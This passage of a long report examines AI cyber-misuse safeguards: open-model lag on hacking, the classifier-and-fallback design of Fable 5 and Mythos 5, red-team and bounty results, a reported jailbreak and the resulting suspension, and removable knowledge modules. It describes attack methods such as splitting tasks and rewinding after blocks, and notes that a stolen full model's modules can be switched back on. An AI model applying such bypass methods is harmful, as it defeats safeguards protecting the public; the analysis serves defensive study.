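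Restrictions on closed models keep an ability from attackers only until an open model has it too. The UK institute estimated this delay by matching each leading open model with older closed models that did about as well. It used 70 short hacking tasks and simulated networks, including the network it later used to test K3. Open models were 6 to 10 months behind in 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026.

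Two other groups made estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines hacking tests into an index for the research institute Epoch AI. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which rated models by how long their tasks would take a human expert.

| Estimate | Open model | Delay behind closed models |
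|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | 5.7 months |

Lyptus also found that the length of hacking tasks that models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which matches its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. So at any given time, the best open models can handle hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

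The estimates agree fairly well, but they average over very uneven progress. The institute warns that its comparison may not hold for the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In July, K3 was still far behind the strongest US models at writing exploits. By October, Moonshot reported a score of 74.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench, close to the 76 per cent that those models had averaged three months earlier. Moonshot ran its own test, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

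Mythos Preview shows how defenders can use the delay. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that an open model had comparable abilities within about five months. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the case for closed models, but Barry's independent estimate of the delay for the same model is only slightly longer.

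At recent rates, controls on a closed model therefore keep a new hacking ability away from most attackers for roughly half a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expected restrictions to delay access by months, and in hacking they have been right so far. The delay is far longer than the two to four weeks gained from Moonshot's filter. How much it helps depends on how quickly people fix the flaws the models find. A reported flaw is as useful to an attacker as before until it is fixed, so organisations that take a year to install updates gain almost nothing from the delay.

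Defenders can also use the delay to estimate how long they have to prepare. The UK institute announced in December 2026 that closed models had defeated its well-protected network. If the delay stays between four and seven months, an open model will be able to do the same between about April and July 2027, at a price many criminals could afford. It could take longer if other developers withhold their best models as Alibaba did, or far less time if one company publishes the weights of a frontier model.

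## One model with two sets of safeguards: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block help with hacking and most biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but was released without the hacking classifiers, to a small group of vetted organisations. Three days later, an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off both versions for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier.

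Anthropic had kept this level of hacking ability from the public since April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company first gave Mythos Preview to 11 large partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a wide release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5, saying that it had been improving the safeguards for months and they were now good enough.

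### How a request reaches the fallback model

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to break into a company's server. While the model processes the request, a *probe*, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks for signs of hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained to classify such conversations. This classifier then blocks or allows the request, based partly on the probe's result. If it blocks the request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch.

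Checking in two stages saves money because the second model reads only suspicious traffic. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, versions altered to imitate jailbreaks, and attacks generated by its own automated attackers. Most of the examples were long tasks with tools, because large-scale abuse depends on such tasks.

Anthropic tried the classifiers on ExploitBench, the test of flaws in Chrome's V8 software on which Kimi K3 scored poorly. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the model usually did some of the work before it was blocked. The model wasn't trying to avoid detection in this test.

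After a block, an attacker can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 provides. In another test, which required turning known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, which is true as long as the classifiers detect the attack.

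### What the classifiers cover

At launch, the classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work on building frontier AI models. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four groups it uses to sort security requests.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Aims to block all of it |
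| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Aims to block it until Anthropic has better ways to identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allows many requests but blocks a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allows it, apart from false alarms |

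The high-risk group includes Anderljung and Hazell's example of a request for help hacking a network, which could come from an intruder or a security team. Anthropic refuses both on Fable 5 and gives the security team access to Mythos 5 once it has checked who they are.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of biology questions related to weapons. For Fable 5 it blocked most biology and chemistry questions, partly because it worried about well-funded attackers and partly because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that carries gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than protein language models built for such tasks, although Anthropic had not trained them for this one. A general model may therefore do some of the same work by reasoning, which limits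 what a developer can achieve by filtering viruses out of a small protein model's training data.

The biology classifier was crude at first. The day after launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The question worked normally soon afterwards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that caused a switch "sometimes comically" broad.

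The restriction on building AI models drew a different complaint, because Anthropic had planned to lower the quality of those answers without telling the user. Critics pointed out that academic researchers could no longer measure the model properly if they couldn't tell whether a weak answer had been weakened deliberately. By the next evening, Anthropic had replaced the hidden measure with the same visible switch to Opus 4.8.

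### The safety margin and its cost

A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, and a developer that wants fewer misses usually has to accept more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the *safety margin*. This margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look clearly safe to get through.

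The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. A jailbreak that makes requests look only slightly safer than they are will mostly unblock those just inside the blocked range, such as requests to look for simple flaws. An attacker needs a much stronger jailbreak to get help with an actual break-in.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers switched models in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, or up to 50,000 in every million. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, a million sessions would include 100 malicious ones. Even if the classifiers caught all 100, up to 49,900 other switches would affect people who meant no harm. Some would be security professionals doing work that Anthropic intends to block on Fable 5, and others would have made requests that only resembled such work.

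An average over sessions also doesn't show which users are most affected. A novelist may never see a switch, while a biologist may see one in nearly every session and gain little from the new model. The average also counts a session with one switch the same as a session with fifty.

The fallback reduces the harm done by each false alarm, which improves the trade-off in Anderljung and Hazell's formula. Someone who asks an easy biology question loses very little by getting an answer from Opus 4.8. An attacker who needs a working Firefox exploit is about 90% less likely to get one. Honest users with hard problems lose more than those with easy ones, but Anthropic would not have sold them this model without classifiers, so they would realistically have had to use Opus 4.8 for everything.

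### Thirty days of records

The probe and the classifier examine conversations as they happen, so they can miss a task that an attacker has split across many conversations. Anthropic therefore keeps all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for patterns across requests and investigate new jailbreaks. It promises not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

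Some customers gave up an important option to accept this. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* points out that paying users could opt out of data retention on earlier models, as regulated industries require. A hospital or bank might be unable to let another company store its records, even if it trusts Anthropic completely.

### Attempts to break the safeguards

Several groups tried to get past the hacking classifiers before the release. Most of the outside testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

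| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
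| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak. This is weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests, because participants had no API access for automated attacks and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker had neither restriction. It split tasks into smaller pieces and rewound the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it, much as an outside developer's software might. It still completed only 5 per cent of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards.

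The UK institute made the most progress in the least time. Another tester had tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. The institute's experts devised their own technique and got answers within hours. They could not reliably complete a long attack, but they were still working on it when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to repair them when someone broke through. This approach works only if the developer notices the break quickly. One advantage over filtering training data is that a jailbreak stops working once the developer blocks it, whereas an attacker who has fine-tuned a published model can use the result forever.

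### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day, while its other models stayed available.

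DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls this the first time government intervention led a company to suspend general access to a model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across the security and technology industries.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company citing "significant progress". The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because Anthropic knew exactly who was using it. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

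The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that the model had become worse at coding and basic biology.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic says it initially received only verbal evidence. But the case for acting is easy to see. Anthropic had written that, without safeguards, people could use the model's hacking ability to cause serious damage, and within three days of the launch someone had got past those safeguards. When a bypass is first reported, nobody can know how far an attacker could extend it. The UK institute had extended its own bypass from single answers to parts of longer attacks in about two days. The government also had reason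 not to wait, since it could reverse a suspension later but nobody could undo an attack.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the bypass was narrow and had produced nothing that other public models couldn't. The company later tested this on eight models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

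Anthropic has the better evidence on the bypass, although it ran the comparison itself. It also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But its 12 June account mentioned only a few minor, already known flaws, and it did not describe the exploit code until 30 June.

Its argument about industry-wide standards is less convincing. A narrow weakness matters more when the model behind the filter is more dangerous, so a government could reasonably demand more from Fable 5's safeguards than from those of a weaker model. But the order suited the problem poorly. A jailbreak works just as well for an American as for a foreigner, so if Anthropic had been able to enforce a ban based on nationality, millions of people could still have used the bypass.

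### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Part of the dispute was about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
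- *Breadth* is how many different targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill with AI an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance when a jailbreak can't be fixed quickly, but they can't lower it.

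Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored high. It would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass would presumably also score 0.

If a jailbreak is scored against existing tools, its score falls as public models improve, even though the total danger has grown. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in OpenAI's comparisons for gpt-oss.

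The scale may also be of limited use in the first hours after a report, because scoring the capability gain requires trying the same task on many other models, and scoring breadth requires finding out what else the technique unlocks. In June, the company and the government took about two weeks to agree on a response. A government that had to decide the same evening would have only a provisional score, probably from the company that made the model.

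### What Anthropic could recall

Because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled, it could take Fable 5 away from every user within hours. It could also repair the product centrally, so when Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the new classifier applied to every user, whether or not they wanted it. OpenAI could not do either of these things with gpt-oss, and Moonshot could not do them with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

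A developer that doesn't know its users can't apply this power selectively. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans or attackers from defenders, so everyone lost access, including security teams, for whom the model was the best tool. A recall also can't retrieve what people have already obtained, so anyone who used the bypass between 9 and 12 June still has the results.

The new classifier did not remove the model's ability to write exploits. Throughout the recall and afterwards, the weights behind Fable 5 could still produce a working Firefox exploit in nearly nine out of ten attempts. Someone who stole the weights would have Mythos 5 without the probe, the classifier, the fallback or the 30 days of records, and the only remaining safeguard would be its refusal training. The arrangement therefore depends on the filter working and the weights staying private.

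### Fewer false alarms in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has since made the classifiers intervene less often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60 per cent less often on security. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with 60 per cent fewer in security and 40 per cent fewer in biology.

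If the two sets of figures are comparable, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16 per cent as many security requests as Fable 5 did (0.4 × 0.4) and about 9 per cent as many biology requests (0.15 × 0.6). A developer can reduce blocking this much by narrowing the safety margin, which lets more harmful requests through, or by building a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean it built a better classifier, but only new attempts to break the safeguards can confirm this.

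Published test scores now partly show how much the safeguards hinder honest users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because the security classifiers interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with security. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a corresponding gap of only 0.7 points on a related test of scientific work, though the tests are too different to compare directly.

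paddo also notes that in Anthropic's own attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful break ran on the fallback model. The classifiers had moved the attackers to Opus, and the attackers then got what they wanted from Opus. The choice of fallback therefore matters as much as the classifier. Fable 5.2 still hands security requests to Opus 4.8, although it uses the newer Opus 5 for biology.

Anthropic has a good reason not to use its newest Opus model, Opus 5.5, for this. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 per cent of 1,829 published software flaws, compared with 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, and 89.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The ability that Anthropic once kept for selected partners is now in a model on general sale, again behind classifiers.

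Anthropic has added a capability-level control for one subject, AI development. While training the 5.2 models, it limited their improvement in some skills that could speed up this work, such as designing better language models. It reports that the models are about as good at these skills as Opus 5.5 and that the limits did not harm their general coding. If so, Anthropic separated two closely related skills more cleanly than Moonshot separated hacking from programming. But slowing a skill's growth during training may be easier than removing a skill the model already has.

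### Who can use Mythos 5.2

In October, Anthropic began granting access by application instead of by invitation. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three access tiers, which cover the Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
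| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government document and sometimes a live photograph. A company that wants Red Team access must also run background checks, use devices it controls, and show evidence of its testing work, such as professional certificates or a redacted report. The US government helps review applications for the Specialized tier. Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing members to this tier. Every tier prohibits extortion, attacks that knock services offline, and physical damage. Biologists apply through a separate programme.

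These checks supply context that a classifier lacks, but a verified person may still misuse the model or have their account stolen. Anthropic therefore still blocks some requests in each tier, requires strong login security and keeps records of use. It is testing monitoring that runs on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which would let regulated companies take part without handing over their records.

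A customer's verification doesn't automatically cover its own customers. A security firm can apply to use Claude for clients if its staff review the results and the clients never send prompts to the model. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let outsiders prompt the model freely. Companies on its enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 in Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, without joining the programme, because the product limits the model to finding flaws and tracking repairs.

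### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI has adopted a similar policy. On 30 April, two weeks after Anthropic started its verification programme, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme (AppSec Santa, 2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, OpenAI gives unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

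A legitimate researcher can get approval quickly. The writer at AppSec Santa was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by the afternoon. But Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help determine which defenders get the best tools. A large bank can easily produce audit reports and a team of certified testers. Access for exploit development goes to organisations that can supply more documentation, so an independent researcher can apply only for Anthropic's Defense tier, however good their work.

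## Models built so that dangerous knowledge can be removed

If a developer filters dangerous biology out of its training data, nobody, including vaccine researchers, can use the resulting model for work that needs that knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that the developer would have to train a second model to offer a version with the knowledge. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, which avoids the cost of a second training run but leaves the dangerous knowledge in both.

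Researchers at Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company that also works on AI alignment, have tried to get versions of a model with and without dangerous knowledge from a single training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It stores what the model learns about each dangerous subject in a separate part of the network, which the developer can later delete.

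### How GRAM works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each containing a large block of simple computing units called neurons. GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each dual-use subject, and the groups for one subject together form its *module*. The subjects in the main experiment were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each module was about 6 per cent of the size of the whole model.

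Ordinary training adjusts all of a model's weights to reduce the error in its next-token predictions. GRAM adjusts different weights depending on how the developer has labelled the text.

1. On general text, the model uses its general weights and learns with them. One time in five, the program also switches on a module chosen at random, so that general skills don't come to depend on which modules are present.
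2. On virology text, the model predicts with the general weights and the virology module together. The program always adjusts the module, but it freezes the general weights about half the time.
3. After training, the developer deletes the virology module, and the rest of the model runs without it.

Freezing the general weights more often makes the removal more complete but leaves the model worse at the subjects the developer wants to keep. Roland and colleagues froze them only half the time, so some virology reaches the general weights by design. A filtered model is never trained on the labelled texts.

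The developer can keep or delete each module separately, so the four modules (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp) allow 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Producing them all by filtering would take 16 training runs, and adding a fifth subject would raise that to 32, while GRAM would still need only one.

This arithmetic is useful only if the modules work together. When the researchers switched on all four modules, the model predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with more than one subject module on at a time.

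### Three experiments

Roland and colleagues tested how well each version predicted text on each subject. They reported the results as a *compute ratio*, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model trained on everything needed to predict the text equally well. A ratio of 1 means the version predicted as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it predicted as well as that model did halfway through its training.

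In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, had removable modules. The researchers compared GRAM with filtering and two other methods, LoRA and MaxEnt. LoRA starts with a filtered model, then adds a small set of extra weights for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the removed topics. The last column gives the ratio after fine-tuning on 128 short passages from each removed topic.

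| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were close to filtering's in every column, while fine-tuning almost completely reversed the unlearning. The ratios for removed topics look high because a model can predict most of a story about aliens from what it learned in other stories. The difference is easier to see in what the models wrote. When asked to continue a story in which a character hears a strange whirring outside his home, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien with the alien module and about tiny silver robots working in the fields without it.

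In the second experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of the four dual-use subjects. Deleting a subject's module reduced the model's ability to predict text on that subject about as much as filtering did, with little effect on general text. LoRA did about as well, but did worse when the researchers combined the extra weights for several subjects.

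Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the removed subjects by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while the unlearned model recovered most of what it had lost. But O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as much text in the inexpensive attack that partly restored their filtered models, and Roland and colleagues accept that a larger attack would probably recover some of the ability even in a filtered model. GRAM therefore seems about as hard to reverse as filtering, but both may still be fairly easy to reverse.

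In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. Deleting a module also weakened larger models more, relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But as they note in their summary, a large model without the module still predicted the removed subject better than a small one did.

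Larger models also seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but the attack used half a million tokens regardless of model size, which weakens this result. That amount was equal to about a fifth of the text on each subject in the smallest model's training data, and about 0.2 per cent of the text in the largest's. A real attacker with a larger model would probably use more text.

### From gradient routing to GRAM

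GRAM grew out of a method that *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced two years earlier. A training program uses a *gradient* to work out how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of those adjustments depending on the training example, so the developer can choose which part of the network learns from each example.

In one demonstration, a small network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. The researchers let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. When they trained a second network to redraw the pictures from the last 16 numbers alone, it could redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

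The method also affected text the researchers hadn't labelled. When they routed only the word "California" to one place in a language model's internal activity, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same place. They call this *absorption*. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, it helps to predict related text, which leaves less for the other parts to learn.

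An early attempt to remove virology knowledge was much less precise. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 common biological terms in a model with 700 million parameters, then deleted the neurons that had learned from them. The deletion harmed the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of virology papers, so they had to repair the model with further training. After this repair and then retraining on two virology examples, the model was still noticeably worse at virology but only slightly worse at ordinary text.

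In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, which they call *knowledge localisation*. They reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and never let labelled text on that subject adjust the rest. They used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to an ordinary model's level took 350 fine-tuning steps, compared with 50 for a common unlearning method and 325 to 350 for data filtering. The method needed about 5 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability.

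They also measured absorption by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read about one million Spanish tokens. A filter would have missed all 144 million unlabelled tokens, and the model would have learned from them normally.

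Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage when they removed half the labels at random. GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, though GRAM scored slightly lower on general ability (0.96 against 0.99). This advantage could matter a great deal in practice, because real labels are never complete. But a real classifier's mistakes aren't random. It might miss nearly every paper in one language, and nobody has tested whether a module would absorb the knowledge in those papers.

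*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) adapts the idea to make about six million Wikipedia articles separately removable from one model. Each article has its own combination of neurons from a shared pool, because a separate module for every article would make the model far too large. Removing an article deletes the facts found only there and keeps those that also appear elsewhere. That suits a publisher who wants one article removed, but a dangerous laboratory method described in three papers would survive the removal of any one of them. To remove the method, the developer would have to treat the whole subject as a single source, as the paper does with the Harry Potter books.

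*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to behaviour instead of knowledge. When the training program detects unwanted behaviour, it does not adjust the part of the model the developer will keep, and it doubles the adjustment to the part the developer can delete.

### What remains untested

The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 500 times as many. Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any of its production models and may never do so. Building it into a commercial training system would take a lot of engineering. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

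All the main results also measure next-token prediction. A model that is worse at predicting the text of virology papers will probably be worse at answering questions about viruses, but Roland and colleagues tested neither this nor whether the model could help with laboratory work.

Removal is more doubtful for cybersecurity than for the other three subjects. The cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on security, networks and operating systems, while the general weights learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Deleting the module makes the model worse at predicting security papers, but it leaves the programming skills that most of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability seems to depend on. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate abilities this entangled.

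A user can also supply the missing facts in the prompt, as with filtered models. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked Roland and colleagues whether GRAM would still be useful once models can work out or look up what they lack. They replied that a company hosting a model could watch for prompts full of virology, but this safeguard applies only to hosted models.

### Matching knowledge to verified users

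A company whose model has removable modules would still have to decide who gets which version. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Evžen Wybitul, one of the inventors of gradient routing, proposes that experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and that the company require a suitable credential for each. In his example, anyone can get basic biology, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

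The system would check each answer as the model produced it. If the user lacked the right credential, it could refuse and explain which verification to complete. This would make it harder to get dangerous information by splitting a request into innocent-looking questions, because each question about viral proteins would need the credential, whatever its apparent purpose.

Wybitul suggests, as an untested idea, using a model's modules to identify which requests need a credential check. The model would switch on its virology module whenever it needed that knowledge, and separate software would detect this and check the user's credentials. An attacker who stopped the module from switching on would avoid the check but also lose the knowledge. GRAM is simpler because the company chooses the modules before the user asks anything.

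He estimates from the topics of a million Claude conversations that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of requests. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. But nearly all of the inconvenience would fall on biologists, and a biosafety certificate is much harder to get than an identity check.

The proposal also links people's real names to their questions, which Wybitul recognises could lead to surveillance and leaks. A log of which scientist asked about which virus could reveal unpublished research or help a government monitor its own researchers. He recommends logging methods that protect privacy. GRAM could also help, because a company could check a user's credential once and assign them a version of the model, without checking every question against their identity. The company would probably still want some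 records of what vetted users did.

Qualified researchers could also lose access because their country doesn't issue an equivalent certificate. Wybitul proposes manual approval until local authorities provide something better. He also accepts that some dangerous projects may consist entirely of steps that harmless research needs, in which case no set of categories would separate the two.

### Stealing a reduced copy or the original

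Stealing a copy with the virology module deleted is roughly like stealing a filtered model, and the thief would have to fine-tune it before it was much use for virology. The complete original would give the thief all of its virology knowledge immediately, along with everything in the other modules.

A thief with the complete weights could turn a switched-off module back on without any training. Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. The module had no effect at 0, but at 1 the 800-million-parameter model's compute ratio on virology rose to about 0.98, while its general ability stayed the same. Switching a module off is therefore a deployment-level control. Only deleting the module from a copy of the model makes the control on that copy capability-level.

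This creates a conflict between cost and security. The cheapest way to serve everyone is to load the complete model on every server and switch modules on or off for each user, but then a thief who breaks into any server can steal the complete model. A company could instead put reduced copies on the servers the public uses and keep complete ones on a few closely guarded machines for vetted customers. Running at least two versions is less efficient, but most servers would no longer hold the dangerous knowledge.

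A developer could also delete the modules and publish what remains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that this research might offer a way to make open-weight models safer. Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, went further in a press release (AE Studio, 2026), saying that the reduced model "behaved as if it never learned that information" even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. The experiments support this claim only for the small attack the researchers tried. Before relying on GRAM for an open release, a developer should at least test it against the much larger attack that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models.

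A developer that publishes a reduced model must also keep the removed virology module secret for as long as people use the model. The module is a small file that fits the published weights exactly. If it leaked years later, anyone with a copy of the model could put it back, and the developer could not stop them. A developer that had filtered its data and trained only one model would have no such file to protect.

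## Stolen weights and copied capabilities

Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model can run it without most of its safeguards. Classifiers, monitoring, identity checks and account bans run on the developer's computers, so they affect only the requests sent there.

Banning a user does little to stop software that runs elsewhere. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), Anthropic found that a consultant in Bamako, Mali, had used Claude to build a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses a model installed on site, so it keeps working after Anthropic closes the consultant's account.

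### What a thief still has to overcome

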